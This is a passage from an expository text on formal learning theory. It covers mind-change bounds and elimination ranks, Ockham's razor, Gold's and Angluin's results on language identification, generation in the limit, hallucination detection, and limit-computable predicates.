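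### Ranking by elimination

We can find the bound without inventing a new adversary for each question. The procedure works in rounds, numbered from 0.

1. In round 0, remove every stream on which some finite beginning settles the question. A beginning settles the question if every stream in K that shares it gives the same answer.
2. In round 1, apply the same test to the remaining streams, as if the removed ones were impossible.
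3. Continue until no streams are left or a round removes nothing.

A stream's rank is the number of the round that removes it.

| Question | Round 0 removes | Round 1 removes | Round 2 removes | Mind changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an incident ever occur? | streams with an incident | the all-clean stream | – | 1 |
| Will there be exactly two? | streams with three or more | streams with two | streams with one or none | 2 |
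| How many, given at most two? | streams with two | streams with one | the all-clean stream | 2 |

**Theorem.** If the procedure removes every stream and the highest rank is n, then some reliable method makes at most n mind changes on any stream, and no reliable method can guarantee fewer.

To stay within n changes, the evaluator considers the highest-ranked streams that fit her data. If the correct answer is the same for all of them, she gives it; otherwise she repeats her previous output. Once she has given an answer, she can't change it until the data exclude all the streams of that rank. Each change therefore requires a fall in rank, which can happen at most n times.

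She can't guarantee fewer than n reversals if some stream has rank n. That stream survived round n − 1, so whatever beginning of it we choose, some stream of rank n − 1 or higher shares that beginning but has a different correct answer. The adversary follows the first stream until the method gives the right answer for it, then switches to the other stream, so the method must reverse its answer to be right again. The adversary can do this n times.

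Luo and Schulte (2005), in *Mind Change Efficient Learning*, proved a version of this theorem for learners who identify an unknown set from its members. They use ranks, an idea Georg Cantor introduced into topology in 1883.

The usual statement of the theorem can lead to two mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that n mind changes are enough if the procedure ends "after n stages". However, the bound is the highest rank, not the number of rounds, since the raven problem takes two rounds but only one mind change. The encyclopedia's procedure also removes whole hypotheses instead of streams. This gives the right bound for the ravens but not for "exactly two incidents". Three incidents establish the answer "no", so the procedure would remove "no" in round 0 and "yes" in round 1. This gives a bound of one, but the true bound is two.

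### Green and grue

Goodman's grue emeralds are another case with a bound of one. Let grue(t) be the version of "grue" that changes from green to blue at time t. Suppose that either all emeralds are green or, for some t, all are grue(t). A first blue emerald at time t establishes that all are grue(t), so round 0 removes every grue stream and leaves only the all-green stream for round 1.

An inquirer who says "all green" until she sees a blue emerald therefore changes her mind at most once. Suppose she instead conjectures grue(3) after one green emerald. Two more green ones refute this. If green emeralds keep coming, she must eventually switch to "all green", and a blue one may then force a second change.

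Goodman's puzzle was that "green" seems simpler than "grue" only because of the words we happen to use. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" (blue before t and green afterwards), "all emeralds are green" becomes "all emeralds are grue before t and bleen afterwards". The elimination procedure gives the same ranks in either language, because it depends only on which streams each finite record excludes.

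The result depends on the background assumptions. Suppose the only possibilities are that all emeralds are green, all are grue(10), or they turn blue at time 10 and green again at some later time. A green tenth emerald would establish "all green", so round 0 removes that stream. It also removes every stream on which the colour changes back. The grue(10) stream survives until round 1, because a change back to green always remains possible. While the first nine emeralds are coming up green, an inquirer who wants to guarantee at most one mind change must conjecture grue(10) or say nothing.

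### Finite differences of open sets

For yes-or-no questions, the number of mind changes corresponds to a way of building sets from open sets. Suppose a method starts with "false", outputs only "true" or "false", and eventually settles on the correct answer. Let Uₙ be the set of streams on which it changes its answer at least n times. Each Uₙ is open, since the nth change happens after finitely many observations. The claim is true on exactly the streams where the number of changes is odd.

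If the method never reverses its verdict more than twice, the claim is therefore U₁ minus U₂. For "exactly two incidents", U₁ is "at least two" and U₂ is "at least three". "Exactly two or exactly four" takes four reversals, and the claim is U₁ minus U₂ together with U₃ minus U₄.

Conversely, if a claim can be written in this way, with each open set inside the one before, an inquirer can decide it by counting how many of the open sets her data have entailed and saying "true" when the number is odd. So the claims decidable with a fixed maximum number of mind changes are exactly the finite differences of open sets. Manna and Pnueli's obligations have this form, and Putnam's k-trial predicates are the computable counterpart.

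### Bounds that appear only during inquiry

In some problems, a learner can put a finite bound on her mind changes only after seeing some data. In an example from Luo and Schulte, an unknown set consists of every whole number from some starting point upwards, and a learner sees its members one by one in any order. She conjectures that the smallest number so far is the starting point. If the first number she sees is 5, she will need at most five mind changes. Before she sees it, no finite bound holds, because the first number could be arbitrarily large.

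Learning theorists describe such cases with ordinals, which extend the whole numbers into the infinite. The first infinite ordinal is ω, and the next is ω + 1. The learner keeps a counter that never rises and must fall at every mind change. If the counter stands at ω, her next mind change must lower it to a finite number, which limits how many changes she can make after that. Starting at ω + 1 allows one extra change before she has to choose that number. Every falling sequence of ordinals is finite, so an ordinal bound still guarantees that the mind changes will end.

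Some solvable problems don't have even an ordinal bound. One example is finding the total number of incidents when the evaluator knows only that it will be finite. After any record, more incidents may still occur, so round 0 removes nothing, and neither does any later round. Luo and Schulte proved that, in their setting, a problem has an ordinal bound exactly when elimination eventually removes everything.

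*A Rank for Discontinuities of Multivalued Functions* (2026) extends part of this result to problems that may have several acceptable answers. The paper gives the possible inputs a rank that doesn't depend on the question, and proves that if this rank is α, α mind changes are enough. Fewer may be enough, because even when the inputs are complicated, the question can be easy, such as whether the first run was clean.

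### Ockham's razor as a way to avoid retractions

Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits their data, a policy called Ockham's razor. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2010), in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, explain why this preference is hard to justify. Simpler theories may be easier to compute with or explain more, but these advantages don't show how preferring simpler theories helps us find the true one, unless we already assume that the truth is simple.

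Schulte and his colleagues answer by defining simplicity through elimination, so that a hypothesis is simpler the higher its rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the resulting Ockham theorem for problems with a finite bound. A reliable method is mind-change optimal if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. Whenever it adopts a hypothesis, that hypothesis is the uniquely simplest one consistent with the data.
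2. It changes its mind only when the data refute the hypothesis that was uniquely simplest until then.

Luo and Schulte require an optimal method to meet the best possible bound on mind changes both for the whole inquiry and from each later point onwards. Under the first requirement alone, an evaluator who said nothing during the first five of at most ten incidents could make five unnecessary mind changes afterwards and still make no more than ten in total.

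If two hypotheses tie for simplest, an optimal method has to wait. Luo and Schulte found that a well-known algorithm by Dana Angluin fails to do this. It learns patterns such as 1x, which stands for every string of two or more digits that starts with 1. After the string 10, both 1x and x0 fit and neither is simpler. If the algorithm picks 1x and the strings 00 and 11 follow, it has to switch first to x0 and then to x. A learner who waits after the first string needs only one change.

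The theory has also had some success in particle physics. Physicists posit conservation laws to explain why certain particle reactions never occur. The mind-change-optimal policy is to adopt laws that permit every observed reaction and forbid as many others as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this policy requires at most n mind changes for n known particles, and on the available data its laws make exactly the same predictions as the conservation laws in the Standard Model, such as conservation of charge.

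In that example, the "simpler" theory is the one with more independent laws. In causal modelling, it is the one with fewer direct causal links. Both theories rule out more, so later data can overturn them in more ways. *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (Kelly 2005) describes simplicity as the depth of nested problems of induction. If there are no incidents, no record can rule out a later one; if there is one, no record can rule out a second, and so on.

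Simplicity in this sense also depends on the question. If the question is only whether incidents will occur at exactly runs 7, 19 and 412, the claim that they will has rank 1 and its negation has rank 0. An evaluator who wants to guarantee at most one mind change must therefore say "true", or nothing, until the data refute the claim. Kelly considers this dependence an advantage, because statisticians also treat a precise hypothesis as the default when they test it against its negation. But it would be unwise to bet on those three runs, and it is hard to see how a rule that leads to such a conjecture could be a guide to what is probably true.

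Kelly doesn't claim that simplicity indicates which hypothesis is true. He compares a fixed preference for simplicity to a broken thermometer, whose reading never varies with the temperature. He defends Ockham's razor on the ground that it avoids unnecessary changes of mind. Suppose a machine emits finitely many particles at unpredictable times, and a scientist who has seen two announces that there will be three. If no more appear for long enough, she must switch to "two", and a third particle may then force her back to "three". Someone who reported the number seen so far would have avoided the switch from "three" to "two".

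This argument works even though the problem has no bound on mind changes, because Kelly compares the methods only from the moment the scientist departs from Ockham's razor. If she avoided a mind change earlier because she missed a particle, that doesn't offset an unnecessary one later.

The comparison is between worst cases. If a third particle appears at once, the scientist who said "three" makes no retractions, while the one who said "two" makes one. Someone with good reason to expect a third particle might therefore make fewer retractions on average by ignoring the razor, so Kelly's argument is persuasive only to those who want a guarantee that holds whatever happens.

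Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, objects that Kelly's argument gives us no reason to be confident in the recommended theories' claims about the world. This seems right. By Kelly's argument, if the evaluator conjectures anything after 1,000 clean runs, she should conjecture that no incident will ever occur. But the argument gives her no reason to expect run 1,001 to be clean, so she would need some further assumption before relying on the system.

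Aiming to converge does not by itself require following Ockham's razor either. *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (2026) studies inquirers who want to eventually stop making prediction errors. Whenever this is possible, they can do it by following a preference order over finite bodies of evidence. The paper notes that such an order need not reflect simplicity or minimize revisions.

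### Reversals from true to false

Counting every mind change equally can also seem unfair, since replacing a false theory with a true one is progress. Genin and Kelly (2015), in *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness*, therefore study cycles, in which a method returns to an answer it has rejected. A reliable method that abandons a true answer for a false one must eventually return to the true one, so a reliable method without cycles never abandons a true answer for a false one. For random samples, Genin studies drops in a method's chance of giving the true answer.

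The bold ornithologist never makes a harmful reversal, because she gives up "all ravens are black" only when a white raven refutes it. Suppose a colleague starts by saying that some raven is not black. He will give this up after a long series of black ravens, and if a white one then appears, his reversal was harmful because his original claim was true.

In the emerald problem, avoiding harmful reversals restricts an inquirer less than minimising all mind changes does. If all emeralds are green, she can conjecture grue(2), then grue(3), then "all green" without abandoning a truth, because both grue conjectures are false.

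Genin and Kelly proved that a reliable method without cycles must obey a form of Ockham's razor, never conjecturing an answer while a simpler one still fits the data. They call P simpler than Q if, whenever P is true, Q is false but no data will ever refute it. A straight-line law, for example, is simpler than a quadratic one. Unlike elimination ranks, this ordering leaves some pairs of hypotheses incomparable.

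Sometimes no reliable method can avoid a harmful reversal. When the evaluator asks whether there will be exactly two incidents, an adversary can make her say "no", then "yes", then "no" again. If there are three incidents, "no" was true all along, so she abandoned a true answer when she switched to "yes". This can happen because "no" covers both fewer than two incidents and more than two. If she chooses instead among "at most one", "exactly two" and "more than two", she may still change her mind twice, but she never has to abandon a true answer.

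## Choosing among infinitely many hypotheses

An evaluator who counts incidents chooses among infinitely many answers, but her log records both incidents and clean runs. Some inquirers see only positive examples. A child learning English, for example, hears sentences that people say, but adults rarely point out which strings of words nobody would say. In a 1967 paper, Gold asked what a learner could still identify from such data.

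### Text and informant

Gold treated a language as a set of strings over a finite alphabet, such as the grammatical sentences of English. The learner knows a family of possible languages, one of which is the target. At every step she receives one piece of data and guesses a member of the family, and nobody tells her whether she is right. Gold compared two sources of data:

- A *text* presents strings from the target language in any order. It may repeat them, but every string of the language must appear at least once.
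- An *informant* goes through all strings over the alphabet and labels each one as belonging to the target language or not.

A learner identifies a language in the limit from text if, on every text for that language, her guesses eventually become correct and never change. She identifies a family if she identifies every language in it. Gold reports in his abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, that a learner can identify the context-sensitive languages from an informant but can't identify even the regular languages from text. The regular languages are a much narrower class, consisting of those that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise.

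### The misleading text

**Theorem.** No learner can identify from text a family that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language.

To prove this, let L be the infinite language and let s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on be its strings. For any learner, we can build a text on which she fails.

1. Present s₁ repeatedly until she guesses {s₁}. If she never does, the result is a complete text for the finite language {s₁}, and she has failed to identify it.
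2. Present s₂ repeatedly until she guesses {s₁, s₂}. If she never does, she has failed on a complete text for that language.
3. Continue in the same way with s₃, s₄ and so on.

If every step ends, the text contains every string of L and nothing else, so it is a text for L. But the learner guesses infinitely many different finite languages, so she never settles on L.

For example, a learner who always guesses the set of strings she has seen so far identifies every finite language but not the infinite language L. If she switches to L after seeing 1,000 different strings, she identifies L but fails on every finite subset of L that has at least 1,000 strings.

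Every finite language is regular, and so are some infinite ones, so the theorem covers the regular languages and every wider class. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson 2004) shows that the argument works even without finite languages, for any family that contains an infinite chain of languages, each a proper subset of the next, together with their union.

### Why enumeration succeeds with an informant

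With an informant, a learner can identify any family whose languages she can put in a list. As with the list of sub-claims about incidents, she always guesses the first language on the list that her data haven't refuted. This works because every other language differs from the target on at least one string, and the informant eventually labels that string. (Gold required learners to be computable, which limits what they can identify even from an informant.)

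The same strategy can fail with text, because positive examples never refute a language that contains the target and more. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, give the example of a family of two languages, one containing all strings and the other only those of even length. If the language of all strings is listed first, a learner whose target is the even-length strings keeps guessing that language forever. She can avoid this by listing the smaller language first and switching to the larger one if she sees a string of odd length.

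Reordering the hypotheses does not help in Gold's theorem. The infinite language would have to come after all its finite subsets, and there are infinitely many of those, so no position on the list is late enough.

### Angluin's tell-tales

In 1980 Dana Angluin found a condition that separates the families a learner can identify from text from those she can't. A *tell-tale* for a language L is a finite set T of its strings such that no other language in the family contains T and lies wholly inside L. In symbols, for every L′ in the family,

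if T ⊆ L′ ⊆ L, then L′ = L.

*Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) states that some learner can identify a countable family of languages from text exactly when each one has a tell-tale. This version does not require the learner to be computable. According to *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026), a computable learner also needs a way to find the tell-tales.

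*If every language has a tell-tale, the learner can succeed.* She guesses the first language on her list that contains all the strings she has seen and whose tell-tale has already appeared in full. The target eventually meets both conditions. If an earlier language lacks some string of the target, she eventually sees that string and rules the language out. If an earlier language contains the whole target and more, the target can't contain that language's tell-tale, so the tell-tale never appears in full and she never guesses that language.

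*If the learner can succeed, every language has a tell-tale.* Suppose she identifies L. Then some finite sequence of strings from L must bring her to a guess that no further strings from L would change. Otherwise we could present all of L and still keep making her change her guess. Let T be the set of strings in that sequence. If some smaller language L′ inside L contained T, we could begin a text for L′ with the same sequence. She would then guess L forever and fail on L′. So no such L′ exists, and T is a tell-tale for L.

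Another family has as its languages the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The set {6} is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, because the only languages that contain 6 are the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and none of these is a proper subset of the multiples of 6. The same reasoning works for every number, so a learner can identify the family from text by guessing the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers she has seen. If the first number is 12, she will change her mind at most three times, for example from 12 to 6 to 3 to 1.

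One family that fails the test has a language for each integer m, consisting of m and all larger integers, plus the language of all integers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use these languages, among others, to explain Gold's negative result. Each language with a smallest number m has the tell-tale {m}. The language of all integers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers has a smallest member m, and the language that starts at m contains the whole set. Without the language of all integers, a learner could identify the family by guessing the language that starts at the smallest number seen so far, as in Luo and Schulte's example. Adding that one language makes the family impossible to identify, even though none of its members is finite.

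### What positive data cannot separate

From a finite part of a text, the learner can conclude only that the target contains certain strings. In the corresponding topology, each basic open set therefore consists of all languages in the family that contain a given finite set T. If the family contains every finite language and an infinite language L, any open set that contains L includes the basic open set for some finite subset T of L, and so contains T itself. So no finite amount of positive data separates L from all its finite subsets.

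A tell-tale provides the missing separation. Once all its strings have appeared, every remaining candidate other than L contains some string outside L, so a text for any of them would eventually refute L. {L} is therefore locally closed, as the theorem of Baltag and colleagues on solvable questions requires. An informant also shows which strings are not in the target, so any language other than L conflicts with L on some label, and {L} is closed.

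De Brecht proves in *Topological and Algebraic Aspects of Algorithmic Learning Theory* that identifiability depends only on this topology. So if two families have the same topology, either both are identifiable or neither is, even if their members differ.

### The dispute about children

Rationalists used Gold's theorem in an old dispute about how much of the mind is innate. They argued that if children could hypothesise any language, the family of possible languages would be too large for anyone to identify from text. They concluded that something innate must restrict the languages children consider, since children learn their languages, apparently without negative examples.

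Some objections to this argument rest on a misunderstanding of the theorem. Johnson cites Terrence Deacon, who attributed the difficulty to the complexity of natural grammars. But the difficulty comes from how the languages in a family relate to one another. A family with only one language is trivially learnable, however complex the language, because the learner can always guess it.

Fiona Cowie suggested that general preferences, such as one for simpler hypotheses, might help children. Jesse Prinz suggested that a child could predict which sentences she will hear and treat a failed prediction as evidence against her grammar. Johnson answers that the theorem covers every possible learner, including those with these habits. A child with any such habit will still fail to learn some language in the family from some text for it.

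His own objection is that the theorem uses the wrong standard of success. Gold's learner must succeed on every text, however strange, but may take any finite time. A real child has to succeed only in normal surroundings and may end up with a language slightly different from her parents', but she has only a few years. Johnson cites an estimate that a child needs about 4,280,000 sentences. Neither standard implies the other, so the impossibility of meeting Gold's standard doesn't show that children need innate constraints to meet theirs. This seems the most damaging objection, because the conclusion about children doesn't follow even though the theorem is true.

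Natural languages may also form a family that satisfies Angluin's condition. Some rich families of infinite languages do, though the example with the integers shows that not all families of infinite languages qualify. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) cites Angluin's pattern languages, such as the strings that fit the pattern 1x, as an early example. Abe showed in 1988 that a "locality" constraint on grammars makes context-free languages, and some more complex ones, learnable in polynomial time by a different standard from Gold's. Gold's theorem can't show whether such a restriction is innate or specific to language, because his model doesn't represent innateness. A rationalist may still reply that such a restriction is what she meant by an innate constraint.

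**Statistical text.** Gold allowed sentences to arrive in any order, but a child hears common constructions often. Suppose sentences arrive independently at random, and the learner knows how frequent each would be in each candidate language. If a construction makes up 1 per cent of sentences in the larger of two languages, a learner of that language has about a 0.004 per cent chance of hearing 1,000 sentences without it. Its absence is strong evidence for the smaller language, much as Prinz supposed.

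This works only if the learner knows something about the frequencies. Otherwise we can turn the misleading text into a misleading distribution. If she would identify every finite language from random sentences, we can make s₂ so rare that she will probably guess {s₁} before hearing it, then make s₃ so rare that she will probably guess {s₁, s₂} before hearing it, and so on. She then has a substantial chance of never settling on the infinite language.

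Assumptions about the order of a text can also help. Johnson reports Gold's result that if a simple kind of program, called primitive recursive, generates the text, a learner can identify every language whose strings a computer can list. The learner can go through the possible programs and guess the first whose output matches the text so far, since any program that produces a different sequence eventually fails to match it. Johnson sees no interesting psychological interpretation of this result, but it illustrates Clark and Lappin's (2011) point that different models of learning can give radically different results about what is learnable.

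### Generating without identifying

Kleinberg and Mullainathan gave the learner an easier task. She has to produce a string from the target language that she hasn't yet seen, instead of naming the language. She generates in the limit if, from some step onwards, every string she produces is new and in the language. They assume that all the languages are infinite, since she would otherwise run out of new strings.

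In the family with the integers, this is easy, and she doesn't need to know whether the target has a smallest number. After seeing 5, she can produce 6, 7, 8 and so on, because every language in the family that contains 5 also contains all larger integers.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation in the limit is possible for every countable family of infinite languages. After t steps, their learner does the following:

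1. From the first t languages on her list, she keeps those that contain every string she has seen.
2. She calls a remaining language *critical* if it lies inside every remaining language that comes before it.
3. She takes the last critical language and produces its first unseen string.

To see why this works, suppose the target is at position z. The text eventually refutes every earlier language that lacks some string of the target. The earlier languages that remain all contain the target, so the target is critical from then on. By definition, any critical language later in the list is a subset of the target. So once t is also at least z, the last critical language is the target or a subset of it, and everything she produces is correct.

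The drawback is that she may draw her strings from ever narrower parts of the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a small range of the possible outputs. They compare her early errors to hallucinations, which are fluent but false outputs. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, defined a form of generation that requires both validity and breadth, and proved that it is impossible for some families.

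For a finite family, Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that the learner needs only some number of different examples, fixed in advance, whatever the target. For any countable family, Charikar and Pabbaraju later found a generator for which this number depends on the target but not on the order of the text. But even for some families of two languages, no algorithm can achieve this if it can only check whether a given string belongs to a given language.

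Generation is not always possible for uncountable families. *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (2025) describes two families that each allow generation but whose union does not. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) characterises which families, of any size, allow generation. It also proves that every family with a successful generator has one that ignores the order and repetition of its examples.

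Other researchers have studied generation from flawed data. Every countable family still allows generation when the text omits infinitely many strings of the target, according to *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025). Feeding a generator's own outputs back to it can do more harm. *GenLimitLib* (2026), which presents a library of formal proofs in this field, covers generators that must propose a whole language from the family and eventually stay inside the target. If earlier outputs can reappear among the examples, there is a family of only three languages on which every deterministic generator of this kind fails, even with unlimited memory. Developers face a related problem when text written by earlier models ends up in their training data.

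### Detecting hallucinations

A generator can succeed without knowing which language is the target, but checking its outputs may require that knowledge. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, let K be the set of true statements and G the set of statements a language model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. A detector receives a text for K and can ask whether any statement is in G. It succeeds if, for every K in the family and every G, its verdict on whether the model hallucinates eventually becomes correct and stays correct.

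Karbasi and colleagues proved that such a detector exists for a countable family exactly when a learner can identify the family from text.

- *From identification to detection.* The detector uses the learner's current guess in place of K. After t steps it checks the first t possible statements and reports a hallucination if any of them is in G but not in the guess. Once the guess is correct, a false statement in G will eventually come up.
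- *From detection to identification.* The learner tests each candidate language as if it were the output of a model. She guesses the first language on her list that contains all the examples so far and that the detector currently clears of hallucination. The examples eventually refute any earlier candidate that lacks part of K, and the detector eventually rejects any that contains K and more.

In the family with the integers, suppose the model can produce every integer. It hallucinates unless all integers count as true. A detector that sees only correct examples would have to determine whether new lowest numbers will keep appearing forever, and an adversary can defeat it in the same way as with recurring incidents.

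Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the family consisting of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, and so on, but wrongly say that no detector exists for it. One does exist, because each of these languages has a tell-tale. The error doesn't affect the theorem, but the example shows that detection from correct examples is sometimes possible even when the family is infinite and one member contains all the others.

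The result changes if the detector eventually sees every statement correctly labelled as true or false. The claim that the model doesn't hallucinate is then refutable, because a single statement that is labelled false and that the model can produce would refute it. The detector can follow the bold ornithologist's method, changing its verdict at most once, and it doesn't need a list of candidate languages.

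Some kinds of negative examples don't help, however. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) studies a verifier that rejects only strings outside some larger set containing the target, and finds that it doesn't make any more families identifiable. An expert who flagged gibberish but never a plausible falsehood would have the same weakness.

There is an alternative to negative examples, although Karbasi and colleagues call them "fundamentally necessary". In *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* (2026), each example carries a trace, an extra mark that can differ from one language to another. A smaller language that contains the larger one's tell-tale then does not prevent identification if at least one of its strings carries a different trace in the two languages.

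### The distance from real training

Karbasi and colleagues see their second result as support for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its outputs. The support is limited because their detector relies on correct labels for every possible statement, whereas people judge only a tiny sample and make mistakes. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a detector needs and what happens when some are wrong.

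They also argue that their simplifications make the negative result more telling. Their detector has unlimited computing power and error-free training data, and it doesn't have to deal with prompts, so detection should be harder in practice. But they overlook one way in which practice is easier. Their detector must be right about every possible model and text, while a developer may be satisfied with one that catches most errors in the models she uses. They describe one method, SelfCheckGPT, that samples several answers to the same question and treats disagreement among them as a sign of hallucination. It lacks the kind of guarantee the theorem rules out, but it may still be useful.

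The positive result about generation is just as far from practice. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner works through a list of languages that includes the target, whereas developers train a neural network by adjusting its numerical weights to fit a finite body of text. Kleinberg and Mullainathan claim that generation doesn't fundamentally depend on statistical regularities, though they accept that developers should exploit them. They don't claim that real models work like their learner, and their result doesn't explain why a particular model writes well after a particular amount of training.

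Some newer work relaxes the demand for eventual perfection. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) lets a generator keep making mistakes forever and scores it by precision (how much of its output is correct) and recall (how much of the target it covers). Karbasi and colleagues propose a similar change for detectors, which would only have to tell whether the density of hallucinations exceeds a chosen threshold.

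## What a computer can settle in the limit

So far, a method could usually be any function from finite data to verdicts, even one that no program can compute. An evaluator who relies on a computer needs a computable method, which means that a single program can take any finite data, calculate the method's verdict, and always finish.

This restriction matters even when she has no data to wait for. Suppose she has the complete code of a program and its input, and wants to know whether the program will ever halt. The code and input determine the answer, so there is a function that immediately gives the right verdict in every case, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program computes it.

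To see why, number all programs, and suppose that a program D always finishes and correctly determines, for every n, whether program n halts on input n. We can then write a program G that runs D on its input n, loops forever if D outputs "halts", and halts if D outputs "does not halt". Let g be G's number. On input g, G halts exactly when D outputs "does not halt", so D is wrong about G.

A program can still be right in the limit. It runs the given program one step at a time, outputs "does not halt" until that program halts, and outputs "halts" from then on. It needs at most one mind change. This is the bold ornithologist's method, with steps of computation in place of ravens.

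### Trial and error

In 1965 Putnam gave the name "trial-and-error predicates" to the properties of numbers that a program can settle in this way. Gold studied the same idea that year as "limiting recursion", "recursive" being an older word for "computable". According to Terwijn (2002), in *Learning and Computing in the Limit*, Gold was apparently unaware that the logician Joseph Shoenfield had already worked on it. In Terwijn's formulation, a set A of natural numbers is limit computable if there is a computable function f such that, for every n,

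lim f(n, s) as s → ∞ is 1 if n is in A, and 0 if it is not.

Here f(n, s) is the program's guess about n at stage s. For each n, the guesses must eventually stop changing, but nothing has to indicate when.

The arithmetical hierarchy shows which sets are limit computable. It is the computable counterpart of the Borel hierarchy, and logicians use the same symbols for its classes. Each class is defined using relations R that a program can decide. A set is arithmetical Σ₁ if it consists of the numbers n for which R(n, u) holds for some u, and Π₁ if it consists of those for which R(n, u) holds for every u. "Program n halts on input n" is Σ₁ because it means that the program has halted after some number of steps. Σ₂ sets have the form "there is a u such that for every v, R(n, u, v)", and Π₂ sets have the form "for every u there is a v such that R(n, u, v)". Sets that are both Σ₂ and Π₂ are called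 Δ₂.

Gold and Putnam showed that this hierarchy applies both to questions about numbers and to hypotheses about data streams. Kelly and Schulte (1995) state the result in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*: the computably verifiable hypotheses are the arithmetical Σ₁ ones, and those computably verifiable in the limit are the Σ₂ ones. Likewise, the computably refutable hypotheses are the Π₁ ones, and those computably refutable in the limit are the Π₂ ones.

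A claim can be at a lower level of the Borel hierarchy than of the arithmetical hierarchy. Suppose each observation is a number, and consider the claim "the first observation is the number of a program that never halts". The first observation settles this claim logically, so the claim is clopen. But to decide it from that observation, a computer would have to solve the halting problem. If the claim is false, the computer can refute it by running the program until it halts, but it has no general way to verify the claim.

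### The limit lemma

**Limit lemma (Shoenfield).** A set of numbers is limit computable if and only if it is arithmetical Δ₂.

*If A is limit computable, it is Δ₂.* A number n belongs to A exactly when there is a t such that f(n, s) = 1 for every s ≥ t, which is a Σ₂ condition. Since the guesses converge, n also belongs to A exactly when for every t there is an s ≥ t such that f(n, s) = 1, which is a Π₂ condition.

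*If A is Δ₂, it is limit computable.* A and its complement are then both Σ₂. So n is in A exactly when some u passes a computable test S(n, u, v) for every v, and outside A exactly when some u passes another, R(n, u, v), for every v. The program merges the candidates for u from both sides into one list, as the ornithologist did in the swan problem, with tests in place of observations. At stage s, it runs the tests for every v up to s and guesses the side of the first candidate that has not failed. Its guesses settle on the correct side for the same reason hers did.

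Emil Post had characterised the same sets through oracles, which are imaginary sources of correct answers to some question. The Δ₂ sets are those that a program could decide if it had an oracle for the halting problem. Trial and error can replace the oracle. At stage s, the program assumes that any computation that has not halted within s steps never will. A calculation that finishes uses only finitely many of the oracle's answers, so from some stage on all the assumptions it needs are correct. Without the oracle, however, the program cannot determine when it has reached that stage.

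No program can decide in the limit, for every n, whether program n halts on every input, because this property is Π₂ but not Σ₂.

### A fixed number of trials

Putnam also considered programs that may change their guess at most k times. He called the predicates they can settle k-trial predicates. Halting is a 1-trial predicate. "This program prints exactly two lines" is a 2-trial predicate, for the same reason that "exactly two incidents" can require two reversals.

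A property is a k-trial predicate for some k exactly when we can build it from finitely many Σ₁ properties with "and", "or" and "not". With m such properties, m mind changes are enough, since a program can start by assuming each is false and correct each assumption at most once. This is the computable version of the theorem about finite differences of open sets, and the same argument proves the converse.

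Some trial-and-error predicates have no such k. One example is whether an even number of the programs on a finite list halt. A guessing program can start with "yes" and reverse its answer each time another program on the list halts. No single k is enough for all lists, because the listed programs can carry out the adversary's strategy. A theorem of Stephen Kleene's lets us write programs that use their own code, so each program on the list can simulate the guesser on that list. The first halts once the guesser has output "yes", the second once "no" has followed, the third once "yes" has followed again, and so on, so a list of m such programs forces the guesser to reverse its answer m times.

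### Refuting a theory without computing its predictions

Kelly and Schulte proved that a computer can test some theories whose predictions no program can derive. Testing a theory by computer therefore does not always require deriving its predictions and comparing them with the data.

A program can refute some hypotheses whose predictions no program can compute. Suppose a laboratory publishes one number a day, and the hypothesis is that the nth number is 0 if program n never halts, and otherwise the number of steps it takes to halt. No program can compute these predictions, since that would solve the halting problem, but a program can still test the published numbers. If the nth number is a positive number k, it runs program n for k steps and rejects the hypothesis unless program n halts at exactly the last of them. If the number is 0, it keeps running program n in the background and rejects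 the hypothesis if program n ever halts. It therefore eventually rejects the hypothesis if any published number is wrong, and never rejects it otherwise.

The checking is possible because each positive report includes the number of steps needed to confirm it. If the laboratory published only "halts" or "never halts", a reader might never discover that a "halts" was false. Kelly and Schulte proved a general result of this kind for hypotheses that predict a unique outcome for every observation. If each observation has only finitely many possible outcomes and a program can refute the hypothesis, another program can compute its predictions. To find the prediction for day n, the second program lists all possible records of a certain length and discards those on which the first program rejects the hypothesis. It repeats this with longer and longer records until all the remaining ones agree about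 day n.

Kelly and Schulte's own example is more extreme, because its predictions encode the true answers to questions at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, so even a program with a halting oracle could not compute them. The claim that a stream lists these answers correctly is an all-and-some statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that R", which is refutable only in the limit. Kelly and Schulte therefore add to each observation the smallest y that works. The claim is now that each listed y works and no smaller one does, which a program can refute. The added data specify where to look, which was Watkins's remedy for all-and-some statements.

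The program that refutes such a hypothesis can't always reject it as soon as the data contradict it. In the laboratory example, a false 0 for a program that halts after a billion steps goes unnoticed until someone has run that program for a billion steps. In Kelly and Schulte's example, the refuting program may also have to wait for later observations before it can check earlier ones. A Bayesian method can't wait, because it must give a hypothesis probability 0 as soon as the data contradict it. So no Bayesian method definable in arithmetic is guaranteed to converge to the truth about this hypothesis, although an ordinary program can refute it.

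Kelly and Schulte constructed the hypothesis for their proof, and they leave open whether any hypothesis of real scientific interest behaves like this.

### Judging a program's safety from its code

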